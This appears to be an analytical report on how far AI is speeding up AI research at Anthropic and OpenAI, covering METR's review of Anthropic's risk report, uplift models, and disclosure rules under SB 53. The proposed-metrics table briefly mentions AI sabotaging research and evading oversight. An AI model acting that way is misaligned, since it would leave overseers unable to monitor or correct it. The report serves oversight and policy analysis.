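In the public version of its August report on the risks from its models, Anthropic had described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

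The public sentence matches Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97, so it was not false. But the uncertainty was too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The most useful thing Anthropic left out was its belief that it might already have passed two.

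Anthropic was more open in other parts of the report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with voluntarily disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. That makes a general policy of concealment less likely, but it does not excuse vague wording about one of the most important numbers.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July, a model crosses the threshold if two conditions hold. Overall capabilities must be progressing, or Anthropic must expect them to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

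This is a different comparison from how fast Anthropic would be moving today without AI. By METR's rough figures, progress is about 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI, and about twice as fast as it used to be. A company could therefore meet the first condition while truthfully saying that AI has not doubled the speed of its research.

METR's baseline also doesn't exactly match the policy, which refers to the fastest sustained rate, whereas METR used an average over nineteen months. A faster baseline would lower the ratio. But AI was already contributing to research towards the end of that period, and excluding those months might lower the baseline and raise the ratio.

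METR assessed the August report separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but not the argument for it.

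An early warning threshold works only if a company acts before it is certain that the threshold has been crossed. By early November Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Based on METR's published findings, Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it. If METR is right that the July models may have crossed the early warning threshold, the warning should plausibly have come a month before Anthropic published its risk report.

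## Whether more AI-written code means faster AI progress

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before rested largely on the models' measured abilities. The amount of code had grown much more, with engineers merging eight times as much per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The extra code speeds up AI progress only if it is useful, it helps researchers do more research, and that research produces better models. Much of the gain can disappear at each step. On fairly standard assumptions, eight times as much code makes AI progress only about 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast.

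### From more lines to more useful code

AI often writes more lines of code than a person would for the same task. Kwa, a METR researcher who has analysed the eightfold figure, looked at ten developers from METR's early-2025 trial who had done some tasks with AI and others without (Kwa 2026). With AI allowed, their changes added about 1.8 times as many lines (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). If the same ratio held at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would be equivalent to about a 4.4-fold rise in code written without AI.

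That correction may be too large for recent code. Output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code when that climb began, and Kwa has the impression that newer models are not much wordier than older ones. If so, wordiness would explain little of the later rise. But the code could bloat unchecked if researchers no longer have time to read it.

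One reader of the analysis guessed that AI uses 25% to 66% more lines than humans for the same function, and up to twice as many once extra tests and instruction files are included. A reply proposed a simple test in which an AI model deletes as many lines as it can from samples of human and AI code without changing what the code does. Anthropic could run this test on its own codebase.

Concise code can still be nearly worthless. Kwa gives examples from METR, where staff have had AI diagram every dependency between a project's tasks, or redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check, which nobody would have done by hand. Redwood Research had earlier guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. A reader objected that developers are still responsible for what they merge, so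 this could only be true if the quality of merged code had collapsed. But code can be well written and pass review yet have little value, as with a dashboard that is of no use to anyone.

Some of the code also goes into products such as Cowork, which help research only indirectly, by bringing in money for chips.

Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as the volume of code grew. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they merge. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This reduces the work for human reviewers, but people or their tests would still have had to catch the other two thirds.

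### From eight times the code to 2.5 times the research

Amdahl's law gives a cautious estimate of how much research speeds up when coding gets faster. Making coding eight times as fast makes a researcher's work as a whole 1.78 times as fast if coding used to take half of their time, but only 1.36 times as fast if it took 30%.

These figures assume that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Kwa points out that this can't be right for Anthropic. If coding took up half of researchers' time, even instant coding could at most double the research they finish, and therefore the code they write. They wrote eight times as much, so they must have changed how they work. Perhaps they now build tools that would previously have taken too long to write, or run ten versions of an experiment instead of two.

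The extra code must have been worth something to the people who spent time on it, and Kwa uses a standard economic formula to estimate how much:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. He sets it at 0.5, roughly the median answer from people he has asked. If other work stays the same and code output rises eightfold, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. This is an estimate of uplift in Redwood Research's strict sense, meaning AI is as useful as having every researcher work 2.83 times as fast at everything.

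The result depends heavily on β, as the table shows.

| Method | Coding took 30% of the time | Coding took 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law, coding eight times as fast | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| Amdahl's law, coding takes no time | 1.43 | 2 |
| Kwa's formula, eight times the code | 1.87 | 2.83 |
| Kwa's formula, 4.4 times the code (corrected for wordiness) | 1.56 | 2.10 |

The formula also assumes that code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At high values they are more like butter and margarine. The formula above is the case σ = 1. Kwa repeated the calculation with other values, again assuming that coding used to take half the time:

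| σ | Implied coding speed per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects cancel out. If code and other work substitute poorly, researchers move their time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in code means that coding has become enormously faster, which frees most of their day for other work. If the two substitute well, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough to produce eight times the code. Kwa rules out values much below 0.5 because they would imply that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time on code, which is hard to believe.

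The cancellation is partly luck, because it works best when code output has risen by a factor of e² (about 7.4), and the eightfold figure is close to that. Anthropic later reported that code output in the third quarter of 2026 was 45 times the 2024 volume. Putting 45 into the same equations gives an uplift of 6.7 at σ = 1, but 3.7 at σ = 0.5 and about 12 at σ = 2. The newer figure, which Anthropic may have measured differently, is therefore much less informative about research than the older one.

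Kwa also considered what happens if AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than code that has to be right. The uplift then falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, or to between 1.8 and 2.1 after also correcting for wordiness. If AI made all the other work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. His central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, and he thinks the true figure is probably above 2.

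Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, a colleague, found a twofold uplift plausible but thought Kwa had changed his view too much based on one metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. The formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6 times.

Kwa's calculation treats the time researchers spend on code as a sign of how valuable the code is. The most serious objection in the comments came from a reader who thought it more likely that code is a poor substitute for other work and that people are writing too much of it. Merged code is easy to count, and both Anthropic and the press report the totals, so staff may come to treat it as an achievement in itself. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes the most direct incentive. But as Kwa acknowledges,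 coding with agents can be more fun than coding used to be, and people may do more of it for that reason. If so, his estimate of 2.5 is too high, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much.

### From more research to better models

Faster researchers still need chips to test their ideas. The formula that Redwood Research applied to the fourfold staff poll has this general form:

pace of research = L^a × C^(1 − a)

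L is the amount of effective labour, C is the computing power for experiments, and the exponent a is how much labour matters. Redwood set a at 0.55. If a is 0.5 and C stays the same, four times the labour doubles the pace of progress, because 4^0.5 = 2.

If research accounts for only two thirds of progress, as Redwood assumed, and larger training runs for the rest, the gain shrinks again:

| Researcher uplift | Pace of research | Overall AI progress |
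|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.26 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.58 | 1.39 |
| 2.83 (Kwa's basic formula) | 1.68 | 1.45 |
| 4 (the staff poll) | 2 | 1.67 |

Leaving out the last step makes Kwa's own conclusion sound more alarming than it should. He guesses that Anthropic will reach a twofold speedup when researcher uplift is about 3.5. By Redwood Research's formula, that is right for the pace of research, but Anthropic's safety threshold concerns overall progress, and doubling that requires an uplift of about 5.3. Redwood understands that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model that would require about 8.

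All these numbers assume that labour can stand in for chips fairly well. Researchers can do this to some extent, by running smaller experiments, choosing them more carefully or making the code more efficient. But some questions can only be settled by training a large model, and no amount of thinking replaces the run. With a lower elasticity of substitution between labour and chips, the gains stop much sooner. These are the results for the pace of research, with a still at 0.5:

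| Elasticity σ | 1.6 times the labour | 4 times | 40 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 2 | 6.3 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.6 | 1.95 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with chips as the part that doesn't get faster. The choice of σ makes little difference for small uplifts but determines almost all of the result for large ones, which is why people with very different views of the future can agree about the present.

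It might also explain why Anthropic estimated in April that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold. In the row for σ = 0.5, forty times the labour gives almost exactly twice the pace. Anthropic hasn't published its model, so this is only a guess. Redwood Research thinks a σ near 1 is more realistic, at least for increases of less than about 30-fold.

Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which would multiply the combined input to research by about 1.6 a year even if researchers got no faster. But AI developers have been adding chips quickly for years, and discoveries tend to get harder as a field uses up the easy ones, so much of that growth may be needed just to keep progress steady.

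### Scarce ideas and scarce chips

People who expect a small effect usually accept that AI writes code very quickly, but doubt that coding was what held research back. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood's post on the staff poll, quantified this view in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), published just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. He estimated that AI had made engineering, including meetings and deciding what to build as well as coding, about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year, and about 1.6 times as fast by April at OpenAI and Anthropic. He estimated that it had made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

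Greenblatt agrees that AI saves a lot of time on particular tasks, and thinks people can now do many of them in a third to a tenth of the time. METR (2026) similarly estimated, from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, that seven of its technical staff were about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks in which they used the agent. But people choose which tasks to use an agent for, and they shift towards the ones where it helps most. Greenblatt adds that AI-written code is often sloppier and that sometimes nobody understands how it works. This is less damaging in research than in a product, because most experiments are small and self-contained.

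He presents these figures as best guesses, mostly without argument, so the difference between 1.4 and 1.6 shouldn't carry much weight. They also describe the period before Mythos Preview, and he raised his estimate for engineering slightly after the announcement. But his reasons for the low overall figure would still apply to a better model. Engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to research, and research is only part of what improves models.

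Finding good ideas may be harder to speed up than running experiments. One reader of Kwa's analysis said that in product work, agents let their team try out more ideas at a lower cost, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic's TASTE test measures this kind of judgement using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers chose the better proposal in each pair, and other researchers agree with their choices an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, at its highest effort setting, agreed 60% of the time, which is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the researchers' rate. The test covers only safety research and measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. Still, the result is little evidence that AI can already choose what to study.

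Chips may be an even tighter limit than the simple formula implies, because some discoveries bring large gains only in very large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical design that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in small runs and by 4 in runs 100,000 times larger. Researchers who test it on a few chips might discard it. A company that stopped adding chips would also lose the part of its apparent progress in algorithms that came from using old ideas at a larger scale.

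Davidson nevertheless concludes that this is probably only a small obstacle to progress from software alone. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for the size of their runs to change much, so little of the measured progress would depend on scale. He wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

### Routine work and better experiments

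Anthropic makes the strongest case on the other side, arguing that most progress is incremental and needs no breakthrough. It describes large-scale research as depending mostly on tools and resources, which determine how quickly researchers can run experiments, how many they can run at once and how soon they get results.

AI-written code clearly helps speed up experiments and analysis, but the number of experiments that can run at once depends largely on chips. Anthropic itself says that doing the work now takes almost no human time but still requires computing power. Its argument is therefore a good answer to the claim that only brilliant ideas matter, but a weaker answer to the claim that chips are the limit.

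Research on where past gains came from gives the argument some support. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of the public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. Collecting, filtering and rewriting text is the kind of laborious, incremental work that agents can take over, so a lot of progress may be possible without new ideas.

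But the experiments were tiny by commercial standards, and the combined gain is only about 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that each year, developers of leading models need about one-sixth as much computing power to reach the same capability. The difference could reflect trade secrets, later stages of training or ideas that work only at scale. This gap makes the split between data and recipes hard to apply to a company like Anthropic.

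In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability than increases in computing power. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and in many cases far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders had tended to assume more. Greenblatt, for example, had guessed about 5 × 10^26 for Mythos Preview.

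If Kaplan is right, research may account for more than the two thirds of progress that Redwood assumed. Raising its share to 90% would lift the overall effect of Kwa's 2.5-fold uplift from 1.39 to 1.52. This increase is noticeable but modest because the share affects only the last step in the chain. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for research. Also, algorithms that people discovered are not evidence that AI sped up their discovery.

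AI could also ease the limit that chips place on research by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight open-ended research tasks, such as curating training data and modelling human preferences. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but could not write any code. A separate coding agent, the same one every time, ran the experiments on a single GPU for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help designing experiments or interpreting results.

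Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the study, reached a given score with 2.3 times less computing than the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Jaffe and Sherburn treat this advantage as a multiplier on computing power, so it increases C instead of L in the simple formula. A 2.3-fold advantage would then make research about 1.5 times as fast with the same researchers and chips.

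That would be a large effect. The multiplier for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the models' final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled every 14.6 months across both periods.

The two results are compatible because scores rise slowly towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that is about 5% ahead throughout would match the expert's final score in half the time, so its small lead would give it a compute multiplier of 2. The fast trend matters more to a company that is short of chips, while the slow trend matters more to one that wants the best possible result from a project.

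The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, picking ones with quick feedback and easily checked results. No model had to decide whether an idea that worked on one GPU deserved a month on a large cluster. The study is good evidence that humans won't keep an advantage in every kind of research judgement, but the judgements that commit the most computing power are still untested.

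The AI Futures Project has drawn the most dramatic conclusion. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

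The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the report implies AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%.

This approach starts from how fast the models are improving, so it avoids the problems with counting code. Under the simple formula, making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires research to go about 2.05 times as fast, which requires an uplift of about 4.2. Greenblatt estimated an uplift of 1.6 for April. AI may have become that much more useful in seven months, or METR may have credited it with too much of the acceleration. Better choice of experiments could also explain some of the difference. If it made each chip as useful as 1.5 chips, an uplift of 2.8 would be enough.

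METR's estimate is too uncertain to distinguish between these explanations. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3 or 3. If AI causes 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.06 times as fast as before in the first case and 1.4 times as fast in the second. AI itself would then speed up progress by a factor of between 1.2 (1.3 / 1.06) and 2.1 (3 / 1.4). The low end matches Greenblatt's estimate from April, which predates all of this year's stronger models.

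Lifland and colleagues also used several simpler methods, which mostly point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Extending the trend in staff's own estimates of uplift gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's ratings of how much work AI leads gives late 2027. When they ran their main model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 made the date later, because it implied slower growth. The agreement between methods is limited evidence, since most of them depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about itself. But they don't depend on each extra line of code being worth much, so doubts about the eightfold figure have little effect on this forecast.

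### Acceleration before coding agents

Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI capability to see which best predicted later models' scores. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch's capabilities index, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines described the data best overall, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

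The fourth measure, from a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier data for detecting a change. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so progress in other areas may have been slower.

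The timing rules out AI-written code as the main cause of this acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024. On either date, Claude was writing only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. The pace of progress at least nearly doubled because people had found a better way to train models.

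A new training method could in principle also explain some of the later acceleration METR found. Epoch's study provides little information about that because it ended in April 2026, only six months after METR's suggested turning point. But it shows why a faster trend alone is weak evidence that AI is doing the research.

Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that help from AI was too small to explain why Claude Mythos Preview arrived with about six months of progress in two. A model can speed up only the work that follows it, so any such help had to come from earlier models. Todd takes Greenblatt's figure of about 1.6 for the speedup in labour, which gives a speedup of about 1.2 in overall progress. Todd thought it more likely that Anthropic had been catching up, had been lucky or had used an unusually large training run. McCandlish's disclosure doesn't rule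 out an unusually large run, because a model can be trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations and still be several times bigger than the one before it.

The latest evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of training. OpenAI has published pretraining loss for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that this loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic's data also suggests acceleration, at least for its newest system. According to the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower loss than the company's earlier models and is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model.

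A sevenfold change in the slope is far larger than any of the estimates linking AI-written code to progress would imply. Even the fourfold figure from the staff poll implies only a 1.67-fold change. Either AI has become much more useful to researchers than those estimates allow, or something else changed as well. In April, Greenblatt expected much of the improvement in both companies' next models to come from larger or better pre-training, and a single large increase in the size of the training runs could steepen the curve sharply even if nobody worked faster. Outsiders would need to know how much computing power went into each model on the graph to tell these explanations apart.

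## What developers must disclose and what outsiders can check

Nearly every figure on how much AI contributes to AI development comes from the developer itself, which chooses what to measure, when to publish and which details to leave out. California's AI safety law, SB 53, does not require developers to disclose how much of their research is done by AI, and most of the records that could confirm or refute their claims are private.

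### Reasons to overstate and reasons to understate

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents, and heavy use by their own researchers is a strong recommendation for these products. It also suggests to investors that research will get cheaper, and to recruits that they will have the best tools. Chan and colleagues expect developers to share strong test results voluntarily for marketing and recruiting, but warn that developers may omit weak ones.

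The same figures can support a political argument. In its June report on self-improvement, Anthropic also argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, according to The Decoder. It published its September measurements days after Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI released its usage figures on the same day that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Both came three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

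The figures could still be right despite this timing, since a company that believes AI is speeding up dangerous work has good reason to publish evidence and ask for rules. But a high figure helped both the sales pitch and the case for regulation. A company's call for regulation would be a reason to trust its numbers more if they hurt the company, but these didn't.

Safety thresholds, such as OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, give developers a reason not to claim that their models greatly speed up AI development. A company that says it has reached such a threshold may have to accept expensive restrictions. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

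A cybersecurity case at OpenAI shows how much a safety restriction can reduce work on a flagship model. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments after early signs of critical hacking ability. OpenAI reported that the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

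Chan and colleagues add that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that researchers might play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations. Whether a company overstates or understates AI's role probably depends on the document, because it has reason to make large claims about usefulness in a launch post and modest claims about danger in a risk report. OpenAI published both kinds of document for GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and both could be accurate.

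### What a false statement can cost

Anthropic's figure of more than 90% appears in a registration statement, which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the statement misstated a material fact or omitted one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they show they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a reason to ask where a number came from.

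A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. An investor might well not care whether Claude wrote 91% or 88% of the code. Section 11 also does little to stop a company from choosing a flattering definition, as long as the number is true under that definition and doesn't mislead. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic has a calculation giving more than 90%, but weaker evidence that another reasonable calculation would too.

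Launch posts and podcast remarks carry less legal risk. Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, can apply to them, even at a private company. But an investor who sues has to show that the speaker lied or was reckless, and that the statement was connected with buying or selling securities. Courts also tend to dismiss vague praise as something no reasonable investor would rely on. The phrase "instrumental in creating itself" would be very hard to prove false, whereas OpenAI's later claim that new rules for dividing work made token generation more than 20% faster is much easier to test.

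A company usually loses more by omitting a real risk from a filing than by including a remote one. Anthropic's warning that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration is therefore weaker evidence than a statement in the same filing about a past event.

### What the law makes developers report

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI legislation. The law's strictest duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

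Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using its models internally. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

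None of these duties requires a developer to report how much of its research AI does, how much code AI writes, or how far AI has sped up its progress. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A developer might discuss automated research in an internal-use assessment if it thought that automation made such an escape more likely. But the public could not demand to see the summary of that assessment, because the law exempts it from California's public records act.

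SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. A boast in a launch post would rarely fall under either ban. A statement about whether a company has crossed an acceleration threshold is more likely to be covered, if the threshold is part of the framework the company publishes under the law. Even then, the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which probably leaves room for judgement calls such as Anthropic's decision to describe an estimate just below two as "not yet" a factor of two.

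The computing threshold may leave out some important models. It counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reported McCandlish's figure of under 10^26 operations for most 2026 Claude models. If that figure includes all of this training, those models are not "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained a single model above the threshold, but it would not have to send the state internal-use summaries about the models below it. More efficient training methods will leave out more of them unless California changes the definition. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which models are covered.

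The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that SB 53 requires public reports, whereas developers in Europe make similar disclosures to regulators. Chan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act also requires some disclosure of computing use. Outsiders can check a claim against what a developer tells regulators under the Act or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI only if somebody publishes that information.

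In its September post, OpenAI asked for a stronger rule, saying that AI companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement. It said it would keep reporting "even without such a requirement", which implies that it knew of no state or federal law that already required such tracking.

### Fourteen proposed measurements

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effect on human oversight. They also rated how sensitive each metric would be for a company to share. The table's middle column describes what someone without access to company records could do.

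| Metric | What outsiders could do | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Test released models | Low |
| AI alone, people alone and mixed teams compared | Run the trials, at considerable cost | Low to moderate |
| Whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage | Little, since the test needs the company's own systems | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Test released models | Low to moderate |
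| Yearly fall in computing needed for a given score | Estimate it from released models | Low to moderate |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Design a common survey | Low |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Design a common survey | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Supply the tracking software | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-made work, and when people found them | Little | Moderate to high |
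| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Little | Moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Estimate numbers from public profiles | Moderate to high |
| How computing power is divided among activities | Estimate roughly from spending | High |
| Computing's share of research spending | Little without the accounts | Moderate |
| What AI may do without human approval | Little | Moderate to high |

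Outsiders can contribute most to measuring what models can do, but measuring what AI actually does inside a company depends mostly on that company's cooperation. Anthropic made a similar point in June, arguing that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

The survey on high-stakes decisions would fill the largest gap in the published evidence. Anthropic's 26% doesn't separate these decisions from routine work. Staff would record AI's role each time the company launched a large training run, divided computing power among teams or released a model. They would say whether AI had supplied the options, analysed them or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. Chan and colleagues suggest building the survey into the approval process companies already use for these decisions.

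Computing's share of research spending would be easier to collect but harder to interpret. A company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else has a share of 80%. If chip prices double and nothing else changes, the share rises to 89% ($16 billion of $18 billion) without any extra automation. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together for reasons like this.

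They also warn that many of the metrics lag behind events, and that progress may not track them closely. AI could take over nearly every task while progress still depends on people to set research direction. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics.

Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive figures, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. They name computing use, spending shares, high-stakes decisions and subversion incidents as good candidates. Confidential reports would protect trade secrets, but the public would have to trust the government's interpretation of them.

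### Anthropic's proposal and OpenAI's reports

Anthropic made its own proposal on 17 September, publishing three measures: how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Huamani reported that Anthropic urged other developers to publish similar figures regularly, using a public method, so that people could compare them over time and perhaps between companies.

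A shared scale would not be enough to compare companies. If Anthropic has Claude rate its records and OpenAI has a GPT model rate its own, a difference between the results could come from the judges. An outside organisation could avoid this by applying the same judge to the same list of tasks at both companies. Even then, a company that keeps more detailed records of its agents might appear more automated.

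Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures like these three. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to ensure that such access produces useful results. METR's heavily redacted report a few weeks later showed why that question matters.

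Anthropic had described computing power as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a passage Wheatley quotes. Yet it dropped METR's planned check of how it split computing power between capabilities and safety. Embedded evaluators could do such a check, but only if Anthropic lets them finish it and publish the result.

OpenAI released its first set of measures eleven days before Anthropic's proposal, and a second report in November. The second report covers agent use relative to labour costs, how researchers spend their time, staff views, code, experiments and a capabilities index. Several of these measures are close to metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed, and the index resembles one Anthropic already uses. It is unclear whether Google will publish a similar set.

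The November report included unflattering results, which suggests that the company wasn't only trying to boast. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They did well on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

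OpenAI explained some of its methods in September, which helps readers judge the results. It said, for example, that its graphs of agents' success rates excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, fail at 20, and the outcomes of the other 40 are uncertain. The graph would show a success rate of 67% (40 / 60), but the true rate could be from 40% to 80%. Publishing the number of excluded tasks would let readers calculate that range.

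Pachocki also proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, which both companies now publish, and on other measurements. They would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. A company could make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning without changing its pretraining loss. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's measurement, because the test text is the company's private code.

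### The records that would settle each claim

| Claim | Record that would settle it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| A model helped create itself | Training logs, the fixes made during the run, and which model proposed each one | The developer |
| AI writes a given share of the code | Full change history matched to the agents' logs | The developer |
| Staff work several times faster | A trial in which some work is done without AI | Nobody, until a company runs one |
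| AI sped up a particular job | Code before and after, test results, and a list of all attempts | Usually the developer |
| AI leads a given share of research | The task list, the judge's ratings, and staff ratings made without seeing them | The developer has the first two; the third would have to be collected |
| AI makes models improve faster | Scores, dates and computing use for all models, plus a record of other changes in research | The developer; METR has seen part of it |

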